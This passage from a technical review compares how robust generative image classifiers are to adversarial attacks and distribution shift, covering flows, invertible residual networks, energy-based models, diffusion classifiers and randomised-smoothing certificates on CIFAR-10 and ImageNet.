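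For a flow with a linear classifier on top, the same reasoning works in latent space. If an image's latent code lies a distance m from the decision boundary, an attacker has to change the image by at least m/Lip(f) to cross it. In a perfectly fitted hybrid with two equally common classes, the median m is about 0.67. At that distance, a stretch limit of 170 certifies a radius of 0.004, which is one brightness step in a single input value. The usual limit of 10¹⁵ certifies a radius of less than 10⁻¹⁵, which is practically no guarantee.

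A classifier can be hard to fool even when its certificate is useless, as Brau and colleagues stress. Its sensitivity reaches the product of the block constants only if a perturbation leaves each block pointing in exactly the direction that the next block stretches most.

### The cost of tightening the limit

Moderate limits on sensitivity reduce accuracy only slightly. Behrmann and colleagues' CIFAR-10 error was 6.69% without a limit, 6.78% at c = 0.9 and 8.71% at c = 0.5. Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2020), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples via Invertible Neural Networks*, extended this work using the original design and a version that is invertible all the way to its class scores.

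| c | Accuracy, original design | Accuracy, fully invertible version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 91.4% | 90.0% |
| 0.5 | 89.3% | 83.3% |
| 0.1 | 76.7% | 65.7% |

A tight limit also worsens the density estimate. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Implicit Normalizing Flows* that turning complicated data into a Gaussian can require a very large stretch, while N residual blocks can stretch distances by at most 2ᴺ. When they lowered c from 0.9 to 0.6, a small residual flow on CIFAR-10 worsened from 3.469 to 3.820 bits per dimension, a loss of about 750 nats per image. To loosen the limit, they built each block from a residual block and the inverse of another, so that a single block can stretch distances by any factor. This improved both the density estimate and the accuracy at every c they tested.

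A short calculation, which is not in the literature, gives an idea of how much stretching a good density requires. Chen and colleagues' residual flow scored 3.28 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that corresponds to a density of 2^(8 − 3.28) = 2^4.72 per input value. A standard Gaussian never exceeds 2^−1.33 per dimension, so the Jacobian determinant must contribute a factor of at least 2^6.05, or about 66, per dimension. This per-dimension factor is the geometric mean of the stretch factors in all directions, so at least one of them must be 66 or more.

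For the median image in the two-class hybrid, a certified radius based on Lip(f) cannot exceed 0.67/66 ≈ 0.01, less than a tenth of the L2 budget that Fetaya and colleagues allowed on CIFAR-10. Rescaling the latent Gaussian would not help, since the margins and Lip(f) would change by the same factor. A class-conditional flow is less constrained because it can move its class means further apart.

### Tighter bounds since 2024

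Much of the gap between certified and actual stretch comes from bounding each layer separately. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, demonstrated this by fitting the line y = 50x. A network with spectral normalisation, the kind of layer-by-layer rescaling used in invertible residual networks, could fit the line only when its nominal limit reached about 100.

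They proposed a network with two parameters that set the limits for the whole map. It starts from a convex function F, computed by a neural network and curved enough to be "1/β-strongly convex", and outputs

f(x) = argmax_y {⟨y, x⟩ − F(y)} + αx

This map scales every distance by a factor between α and α + β, regardless of how many layers F has. However, it requires solving an optimisation problem for every input and can only be the gradient of a convex function. BiLipNet, a competing design from the same year, combines orthogonal layers with layers that have certified upper and lower bounds. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi note that composing many such layers may loosen the overall bound again.

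Better estimates for existing networks have brought smaller gains. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) estimates how much a network can stretch distances near a given image, instead of everywhere. On an MNIST classifier, the resulting average certified radius was 6.14 times larger than with the trivial bound, but a gain that size would hardly matter for a bound of 10¹². *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) reports that normalisation layers can make Lipschitz constants grow exponentially even when each layer's norm is tightly controlled, so any bound that ignores rescaling layers is suspect.

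Another approach is to build networks that never increase distances. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve all lengths and so keep the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants a tight bound on the network's own. Most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters, while the largest versions of LipNeXt have one to two billion. On ImageNet, it improves certified accuracy by up to 8% over previous Lipschitz networks at an L2 budget of 1.

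LipNeXt is not invertible, because it pools its features, and it has no density model. A flow that never stretched distances would be a poor density model. With a standard Gaussian latent code, it would score at least 9.33 bits per dimension, which is worse than the 8 bits scored by assigning equal probability to all 256 brightness levels.

### Attacks on a fully invertible residual network

Bai and colleagues trained their fully invertible network, with c = 0.9, for classification alone and then attacked it. They replaced the original design's final ReLU, average pooling and linear layer, which all discard information, with leaky ReLUs and Householder reflections. These reflections mirror a vector in a plane and can be undone exactly. The network outputs the class scores and all the remaining dimensions.

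| Attack | Accuracy | Average L2 change in the image | Average L2 change in the latent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.00% | – | – |
| Fast gradient sign method | 20.98% | 1.73 | 25.3 |
| PGD | 7.71% | 1.52 | 23.9 |
| CW | 7.81% | 0.085 | 1.90 |

The latent code in the table is the output of the residual blocks, just before the final classification layers. PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 left the network less accurate than random guessing. CW was equally effective with an average change of 0.085, about two thirds of the L2 budget that Fetaya and colleagues used.

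Neither invertibility nor the usual limit on sensitivity was enough to protect this network. The experiment does not show whether they helped a little, because Bai and colleagues did not attack an ordinary network for comparison. They also did not attack the versions trained with tighter limits (c = 0.5 and c = 0.1), where a benefit would be more likely.

The latent code moved about 16 times as far as the image under PGD and 22 times as far under CW. The network's name, i-ResNet 64, suggests 21 blocks of three convolutions each. Such a network could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 100,000, even with L = c³, so the attacks needed only a tiny fraction of the stretch that bound allows.

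Bai and colleagues then combined the class scores of an attacked image with the remaining output dimensions of the original, and vice versa, and inverted both combinations. The resulting images no longer looked like natural pictures. A successful attack had changed both parts of the output together, which surprised the researchers because only the class scores affect the label.

The attacker's budget makes the result less surprising. A small change δ in the image changes the outputs by roughly J(x)δ, which generally has components in every dimension. Changing the class scores while keeping the other dimensions fixed requires one particular δ, which can be very large. Bai and colleagues suggested that patterns in the other dimensions might reveal attacks, but did not build a detector.

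### Small latent changes and large image changes

Bai and colleagues also tried attacking the latent code directly, which avoids repeated passes through the residual blocks. They set the class scores so that a wrong class scored slightly higher than the others. They then adjusted the other dimensions to keep the latent code as close as possible to the original, and ran the residual blocks backwards to get an image.

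The latent code moved by only 0.059 on average, but the image moved by 9.57, which is more than six times the average change under PGD and almost half the typical distance between two unrelated CIFAR-10 images. Many of the attacked images still looked normal, but others changed completely.

A two-sided bound on a flow's sensitivity still allows it to stretch some directions much more than others. Suppose a flow multiplies one direction in the image by 20 and another by 1/160. A latent step of 0.06 then corresponds to an image change of 0.003 along the first direction and 9.6 along the second. An attack that minimises latent distance does not favour the first direction, whereas PGD and CW work in image space and benefit from directions that the network stretches. The distance from a latent code to the decision boundary is therefore a poor measure of robustness unless the flow stretches all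 directions by similar amounts.

### When the inverse explodes

Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, showed that coupling flows can have a far more extreme mismatch. In an affine coupling block, the derivative of y₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁) with respect to x₁ contains the term x₂ · s′(x₁) · exp(s(x₁)), which grows with x₂, so no single limit on stretching holds for all inputs. Additive blocks, which only shift x₂ by t(x₁), have such a limit if t does, and so do their inverses.

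Strong shrinking can destroy information in practice, even when an inverse exists mathematically. In one example, every block multiplies a value by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. After nine blocks, the original value contributes about a billionth of its size to the output. Single-precision arithmetic rounds that contribution away, so no inverse can recover the original value.

The same problem occurred in Glow-style classifiers for CIFAR-10. The table gives the smallest and largest singular values of each network's Jacobian. One of the two extra training terms penalises large changes in the output after small random changes in the input, for both the network and its inverse. The other is the ordinary density loss with a small weight.

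| Coupling blocks | Extra training term | Accuracy | Smallest stretch | Largest stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | None | 89.73% | 0.061 | 4,400 |
| Additive | Sensitivity penalty | 89.71% | 0.087 | 26 |
| Additive | Density | 89.52% | 0.039 | 66 |
| Affine | None | 89.07% | 0.0000000000019 | 1,700 |
| Affine | Sensitivity penalty | 89.47% | 0.096 | 15 |
| Affine | Density | 89.71% | 0.035 | 77 |

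The affine classifier without an extra term was no longer invertible in practice, so the claim that invertible networks cannot discard information did not hold for it. Adding either extra term made it invertible again with almost no loss of accuracy.

The last column also shows that a little density training reduced the largest stretch by a factor of 67 in the additive network and 22 in the affine one, although Nalisnick and colleagues predicted that density training makes a flow more sensitive. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues explain this by writing log |det J(x)| as the sum of the logarithms of the stretch factors. Doubling a factor of 0.01 raises this sum as much as doubling a factor of 100 but takes a much smaller absolute change, so training mainly enlarges the small factors. The Gaussian term also discourages large outputs.

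This is evidence about sensitivity rather than robustness, because the classifiers were not attacked. A label-only network can also scale up all its outputs, which increases its margins along with its stretch. Scaling cannot explain the whole change, though, because the ratio of the largest to the smallest stretch also fell, from 72,000 to 1,700 in the additive network.

Density training stabilises a flow only near its training images. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues found that a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 failed to reconstruct any of the random-noise images they tested, and failed on 25% to 39% of the images in three datasets of textures, places and everyday objects. A residual flow reconstructed them all. When the computed map is not invertible, the change-of-variables formula does not apply, so the resulting likelihood is not meaningful.

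Such failures can occur very close to real images. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues searched the slightly noisy copies of training images that flows train on, and found some that the model reconstructed badly. A likelihood test may therefore rely on invalid densities even for slightly altered photographs. These failures do not explain the high likelihoods that Glow assigns to house numbers, because the model reconstructed all of those images successfully.

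### Changing the image without changing the scores

Even when the inverse is computed exactly, the classifier may ignore some of the information it keeps. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues exploited this with an attack that needs no optimisation. They ran two images, A and B, through an invertible classifier, combined the class scores zₛ of A with the remaining outputs zₙ of B, and inverted the combined output.

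The resulting image looked like image B but had exactly the class scores of image A, and on ImageNet this held for all 1,000 class probabilities. Invertibility makes the attack easy but does not cause the weakness, because Jacobsen and colleagues used 3,000 steps of gradient descent to produce similar images for an ordinary, non-invertible ResNet.

An invariance-based adversarial example is an image whose true class has changed while the classifier's output has not. If image A is altered until it looks like image B but still gets A's label, the result can also be an ordinary adversarial example relative to B. However, the attack that produces these images does not limit their distance from A or B, so it does not show that a small change is enough to produce one.

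A toy classifier for the two-sphere task of Gilmer and colleagues has this weakness, yet it made no errors on random points. It measures a point's distance from the centre using every coordinate except the last, which hardly affects the distance for random points. But an attacker can move any point from the small sphere to the large one by changing only that coordinate, and the classifier's output will not change.

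A large change to an image can leave a residual flow classifier's output unchanged. The flow's limits on shrinking guarantee that the change moves the latent code, but the whole movement may lie in dimensions that the classifier ignores. A ten-class flow with equal covariances bases its decision on at most nine directions in latent space, so on CIFAR-10 it ignores at least 3,063 of the 3,072 dimensions.

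In theory, density training has an advantage here. If a class-conditional flow with equal covariances fitted the data perfectly, the part of the latent code that the classifier ignores would have the same distribution in every class. Swapping that part between two images would then change their style or background but not their class.

### Independence cross-entropy

Jacobsen and colleagues aimed for the same separation with their second classifier, D, which sees only zₙ. They call the resulting loss independence cross-entropy:

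min over the network, max over D: −log p(y|zₛ) + log D(y|zₙ)

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second trains D to find label information in zₙ and trains the network to remove it. The likelihood term on zₙ also helps because, together with the classification loss, it reduces the mutual information between zₛ and zₙ.

On MNIST, the main classifier's error was 0.38% with the new loss and 0.39% with ordinary training. After ordinary training, a separate classifier given only zₙ had an error of 0.34%, so the ignored outputs predicted the digit slightly better than the scores did. With the new loss, the separate classifier's error rose to 27.70%, and exchanging zₙ between images changed a digit's style but no longer turned it into another digit.

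The separation was still far from complete. The second classifier was right 72% of the time, compared with about 10% for random guessing among ten digits. By Fano's inequality, which relates error to information, zₙ must have contained at least about 1.6 of the label's 3.32 bits. Jacobsen and colleagues' theorem for their loss assumes that zₙ contains no information about the label.

They also tested whether the loss helps when a misleading cue disappears. In one version of MNIST, the position of an added pixel revealed the digit during training, but the test images lacked that pixel. In another, each digit had its own type of background texture during training, but the test images had random textures.

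| Network and loss | Error without the pixel | Error with random textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary loss | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Invertible network, ordinary loss | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, independence cross-entropy | 34.73% | 59.99% |

Switching to the invertible network accounts for 17 of the 39 points of improvement in the first test and about half of the 28 points in the second, though some of that gain may come from other differences between the two architectures. The new loss accounts for the rest. Even the best network still misclassified a third of the digits when one pixel was removed from each.

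## Whether the weakness belongs to flows or to generative classification

Neither invertibility nor a limit on stretching has given flow-based classifiers much protection. Perhaps Glow was too weak a density model, and a better one would make a robust classifier. Other generative classifiers help test that idea because they combine the density and the label in different ways.

### The check on PixelCNN++

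Fetaya and colleagues trained a class-conditional PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 to test whether their results were specific to flows. PixelCNN++ is autoregressive, meaning it predicts pixels in sequence, and it needs no invertible layers. It normally predicts each pixel with a mixture of ten distributions, and they assigned one of the ten to each class.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
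|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | Plain class likelihood | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| PixelCNN++ | Plain class likelihood | 25.5% | 3.05 |
| Glow | Reweighted | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| PixelCNN++ | Reweighted | 85.8% | 3.34 |

Under plain likelihood training, PixelCNN++ modeled density better than the flow by about 890 nats per image, but its classification accuracy was 31 percentage points lower. Neglect of the label is therefore not unique to flows, and a better density score does not fix it.

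Reweighting made PixelCNN++ better than Glow on both measures. The reweighted PixelCNN++ loss multiplies the label term by 1,000, so λD is about 0.001, compared with just under 1 for Glow. Fetaya and colleagues report only this reweighted setting, so it is unclear whether PixelCNN++ needed such a small generative weight.

They say that PixelCNN++ behaves similarly to their flows, but their published results for it cover only accuracy and likelihood. These results extend their finding about neglected labels to a second type of model, but not the result of the boundary attack.

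### Better generation, worse classification

In 2025, Chen, Inouye and Gao found the same conflict in a much newer model. Their classifier uses a visual autoregressive (VAR) model, which turns an image into 680 discrete tokens arranged in grids from coarse to fine. The model predicts each grid from the coarser ones and the class, and multiplying the token probabilities gives the likelihood of the image under that class.

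They compared four model sizes on 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better generators.

| Model | Accuracy | FID | Accuracy after fine-tuning | FID after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d16 (smallest) | 83.30% | 12.00 | 88.68% | 4.03 |
| d20 | 80.80% | 8.48 | 88.90% | 3.02 |
| d24 | 75.68% | 6.20 | 84.92% | 2.63 |
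| d30 (largest) | 64.96% | 5.26 | 71.64% | 2.54 |

A larger model predicts the next tokens well even when given the wrong class, because the coarser grids already show most of the image's structure. As the model grows, the likelihoods under the correct and wrong classes both rise, and the class makes less difference. The fine-tuning raises the likelihood under the correct class and lowers it under a wrong one. It improved accuracy at every size, but the largest model still classified far worse than the smallest.

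The score-based classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues beat the Glow classifiers on both accuracy and density estimation, yet PGD fooled it on every image tested. This is the clearest evidence that a better density model would not be enough to make a generative classifier robust.

The same caution applies to flows that use transformer layers instead of Glow's convolutions. Neither a better density score nor higher accuracy would by itself make such a flow a robust classifier. A useful test would be the detection-aware boundary attack that defeated Glow.

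### Joint energy-based models

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, obtained a density from an ordinary classifier. A classifier gives each class a score f_y(x), and adding the same constant to all the scores leaves the label probabilities unchanged. Their joint energy-based model, or JEM, uses this spare degree of freedom to represent the density:

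p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

p(x) = Σ_y exp(f_y(x)) / Z

The constant Z makes the total probability equal one. It is infeasible to compute for images, but it cancels in Bayes' rule, as the Jacobian determinant does in a flow. The network can therefore be a standard Wide ResNet.

Because Z is unknown, log p(x) cannot be computed directly, so training raises the density of real images and lowers that of images generated by the model. To generate an image, the sampler starts from random noise or an earlier sample and takes 20 steps, each following the gradient towards higher density and adding a little noise. Each step takes about as much computation as one iteration of ordinary training. A full training run took about 36 hours on one GPU, and runs regularly diverged and had to be restarted.

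JEM's loss weights log p(x) and log p(y|x) equally, which is nominally λ = 1. JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a Glow classifier at that weight reached 56.8%. The two weights are not really comparable, because JEM's short sampling runs give a biased estimate of the density gradient. When Grathwohl and colleagues trained on log p(x|y) instead, which is nearly the same objective in theory, accuracy fell to 30.1%.

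The JEM evaluation used 300 random CIFAR-10 images and both L2 and L-infinity norms. Its PGD attack ran for 40 steps with 20 random restarts and searched for the smallest successful perturbation budget for each image. JEM was noticeably more robust than the same network with ordinary training, but less robust than adversarially trained networks at many budgets. PGD also succeeded more often than the boundary attack and another gradient-free attack. The CIFAR-10 flows showed the reverse pattern, which is a sign of gradient masking that JEM does not show.

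JEM can also refine an image before classifying it by running the sampler from it for one or ten steps. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), which studies JEMs as generative classifiers, describes this as moving an input towards regions more probable under the model. Robustness increased with the number of steps, even though the attacker could use gradients through the sampler averaged over five runs. The sampler adds noise of only about 1.3 brightness levels per input value, so the movement towards higher density probably helps more than the noise.

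Without refinement, JEM adds no noise at test time and takes no more compute to run than an ordinary classifier, so its advantage must come from training, though not necessarily from an accurate density. Grathwohl and colleagues point out that their training resembles adversarial training. Both methods use gradients to create images that strongly activate the network, then train the network to respond less to them, which likelihood training for a flow does not do.

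An earlier energy-based model fits this explanation. It was only 49.1% accurate on CIFAR-10, but under L-infinity attacks it was more robust than JEM at budgets above 12 and more robust than the adversarially trained network above 18. (The units appear to be brightness steps.)

JEM's density is also better than Glow's at detecting unfamiliar images, though still modest. On a scale where 50 is guessing, JEM's density scored 67 at separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers, compared with 5 for Glow's. It scored 65 at separating real CIFAR-10 images from blends of two, which Glow could not tell apart. The confidence of an ordinary Wide ResNet scored higher on both tasks, at 93 and 77. Grathwohl and colleagues did not test whether rejecting low-density images would stop attacks.

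### Diffusion classifiers

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To use one as a classifier, add Gaussian noise to an image at many levels and have the network estimate the clean image from each noisy copy, once for every possible class. The score for class y is

−Σₜ wₜ · average of ‖h(x + σₜε, σₜ, y) − x‖²

Here h is the network's estimate, σₜ is the noise level, ε is Gaussian noise and wₜ is a weight. The classifier picks the class with the smallest weighted error. With one choice of weights, the score is a lower bound on log p(x|y), up to a constant.

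In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) built such a classifier for CIFAR-10. It adjusts each image to raise its likelihood before classifying it. The classifier kept 75.67% accuracy under L-infinity attacks of up to 8/255. The attacks combined AutoAttack with gradients through the whole defence. These gradients varied little between runs, so randomness is less likely to have masked them.

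Zimmermann and colleagues' classifier, which failed completely at the same budget, also relied on a denoising network. The main difference is that their classifier scores each class by a likelihood computed through a continuous flow, whereas the diffusion classifier averages reconstruction errors over random noise. The networks and attacks also differ, so the comparison is suggestive but not controlled.

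The same group's next paper, *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), shows that a good classification score can be far from a likelihood. It compares several sets of weights with the same network on 512 unattacked CIFAR-10 images.

| Weights on the noise levels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | 94.92% |
| Proportional to 1/σ | 90.23% |
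| Equal | 85.76% |
| From the likelihood bound | 44.53% |

The weights from the likelihood bound grow roughly as 1/σ³ as the noise fades, so they emphasise fine detail, most of which has little to do with the class. Chen and colleagues instead propose that accuracy drops whenever the test weights differ from the training weights. Under either explanation, the accurate version of this classifier does not rank the classes by its best available bound on the likelihood. Zimmermann and colleagues classified well using likelihoods, so the low figure does not show that likelihoods classify poorly in general.

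The 2023 paper also argues that an optimal diffusion classifier would be robust. If the model minimises its loss over a finite set of images, the classifier compares an input with weighted averages of the examples in each class and chooses the class with the closest match. A perturbation of at most 8/255 will rarely bring an image nearer to another class, because unrelated images are much further apart than that. But the analysis assumes that the set includes the test images, so it applies to a model that has memorised them and is weaker evidence about one that has to generalise to new images.

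A stronger attack could still lower the 75.67% figure. Chen and colleagues cut the accuracy of DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model before an ordinary classifier sees them, from 71.29% to 44.53% at this budget. *FlowPure* later reported that purification defences, including its own flow-based one, all lost much of their robustness under fully adaptive attacks. These defences rely on an ordinary classifier, so the results do not apply directly to a diffusion classifier, but they are a reason to prefer robustness guarantees to accuracy measured under attack.

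### What the noise contributes

The 2024 paper proves that a diffusion classifier's output cannot change abruptly. The network's estimates lie between 0 and 1, and averaging a bounded function over Gaussian noise makes it smooth, however irregular the original function is. The resulting bound on the Lipschitz constant does not depend on the network having learned an accurate density, so it would also hold for an untrained network, although that network's labels would be useless.

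The resulting guarantee is weak. The average certified radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.0002 in L2 distance, about a twentieth of one brightness step in a single input value. Giving all noise levels equal weight raised it to 0.009, and ignoring noise levels up to 0.5 raised it to 0.156. The certified radius grows as the score relies more on heavily noised copies, but it is only a lower limit on robustness. Chen and colleagues caution that emphasising heavy noise could shrink the true robust radius.

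To get larger certificates, they turned to randomised smoothing, which works with any classifier. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and outputs the most common label. If the winning label has probability at least p among the noisy copies, no L2 change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, with σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7%, the radius is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Noise of this size has an L2 length of about 14 on a CIFAR-10 image, so it drowns out the attacker's perturbation. The difficulty is that the classifier has to recognise the noisy copies.

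Chen and colleagues adapted the diffusion classifier to noisy inputs. The adapted classifier estimates the clean image once, adds further noise to the input, and chooses the class whose later estimates best match the first. The researchers also used the same diffusion model to clean noisy inputs for an ordinary Wide ResNet, so the two approaches can be compared. The table gives the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three L2 radii.

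| Classifier under smoothing | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network trained on noisy images | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, then Wide ResNet | 76.6% | 59.8% | 41.0% |
| Diffusion classifier for noisy images | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% |

All three rows use noise, so the noise alone cannot explain the differences between them. Replacing the Wide ResNet with generative classification added about 6, 11 and 14 percentage points. Smoothing provides the guarantee, and the diffusion model makes the classifier more accurate on the noisy copies. With a sample of 512 images, each figure has a margin of error of roughly four points, so the larger gains at the larger radii are more reliable.

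Generative classification can therefore be robust on CIFAR-10. The radius of 0.25 is nearly twice the L2 budget at which the boundary attack caused the Glow classifiers to misclassify every image undetected. Unlike those classifiers, this classifier averages over noise at test time. One could also smooth a flow and apply the same formula, but the certificate would be useful only if the flow could classify heavily noised images.

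The certificates behind the best CIFAR-10 results took about a billion network evaluations per image. A version with a tenth of the computation still certified 80.7% of images at radius 0.25. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the method certified 38.3% at radius 0.5, and one image took about 28 hours on one GPU. Chen and colleagues accept that the benefits are mainly theoretical. An ordinary prediction takes far less computation, about 80 evaluations for ten classes, because eight noise levels were enough to preserve clean accuracy.

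Noise can also help a generative classifier that is not under attack. Chen, Inouye and Gao found that a visually negligible disturbance to an image's features changed 69% of the VAR model's tokens. Averaging the likelihood over ten such disturbances raised accuracy from 83.30% to 88.26%. The token changes suggest that the likelihood is sensitive to small disturbances, but the researchers did not test whether an attacker could exploit this sensitivity.

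### The comparison with adversarial training

The best adversarially trained model in the 2023 comparison kept about 70.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, 4.77 points below the diffusion classifier. The adversarially trained model needs only one pass through the network per image. Its training set included images generated by a diffusion model, so generative models had already improved the leading discriminative defence.

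The diffusion classifier's advantage was larger, at more than 30 points, against attack types that the adversarially trained models had not seen in training. This is a strong argument for the generative approach, because real attackers do not have to use the norm the defender chose.

The 4.77-point lead dates from 2023 and does not show which approach is ahead now, although the competitive RobustBench entries still relied on adversarial training in 2026.

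| Classifier on CIFAR-10 | Norm and budget | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow with likelihood test | L2, 0.13 | Detection-aware boundary attack | Undetected errors on all images |
| Score-based likelihood classifier | L-infinity, 8/255 | PGD | 0% correct |
| JEM | L2 and L-infinity, many budgets | PGD and gradient-free attacks | Better than ordinary training, often worse than adversarial training |
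| Diffusion classifier (2023) | L-infinity, 8/255 | Adaptive attacks with AutoAttack | 75.67% correct |
| Adversarial training (best in 2023 comparison) | L-infinity, 8/255 | AutoAttack | About 70.9% correct |
| Smoothed diffusion classifier (2024) | L2, 0.5 | Mathematical guarantee | 70.7% certified |

The certified result in the last row is not directly comparable with the L-infinity results. When every input value changes by the same amount, an L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees safety only up to 2.3 brightness steps per value. A guarantee for eight steps would need a radius of 1.74.

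The ImageNet results of Mackowiak and colleagues cannot be compared on this scale either, because they are average perturbation sizes, which do not determine how many images a model still classifies correctly within a fixed perturbation budget.

Their perturbations are also not measured in either standard norm. An average colour change of 0.016 over all 50,176 pixels implies an L2 length of at least 224 × 0.016 ≈ 3.6. The length is greater if the change is concentrated in a few pixels, and the average gives no useful upper limit. Converting the results would require the smallest successful perturbation for each image, measured in the benchmark's norm.

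### Distribution shift is a separate test

Some evidence that generative classifiers are robust comes from tests on unfamiliar kinds of images, with no attacker involved. In a 2025 study of shortcuts, Li and colleagues note that earlier work found that adversarial robustness does not generally transfer to robustness under distribution shift. Success on one kind of test is therefore weak evidence about the other.

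Chen, Inouye and Gao compared the fine-tuned VAR classifier with a diffusion classifier and a ResNet-50 on subsets of about 100 classes. They ran no adversarial attacks. (ImageNet-A has "adversarial" in its full name, but its photographs are unmodified.)

| Test images | VAR classifier | Diffusion classifier | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 89.3% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 34.0% | 53.7% | 45.5% |
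| ImageNet-R, art and other renditions | 33.1% | 38.3% | 44.0% |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual positions | 24.5% | 29.4% | 34.7% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to mislead | 10.0% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

The diffusion classifier recognised drawings better than the ResNet-50, but the VAR classifier was worse than both, and the flow of Mackowiak and colleagues was the worst of the four. Chen, Inouye and Gao infer that the diffusion classifier's advantage probably comes from training to remove noise, not from the generative objective itself.

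The diffusion classifier's higher scores also required far more computation, about 415,000 billion operations per image, compared with 4,649 billion for the VAR classifier, 9.2 billion for the flow and 4.1 billion for the ResNet-50.

Denoising cannot explain every benefit under distribution shift, however. Li and colleagues also trained an autoregressive generative classifier to recognise toxic online comments. This model predicts text one token at a time and is not trained to remove noise. Its accuracy on the hardest group of comments was 61.4%, compared with 53.3% for standard discriminative training, although its overall accuracy was lower, at 79.8% against 90.6%.
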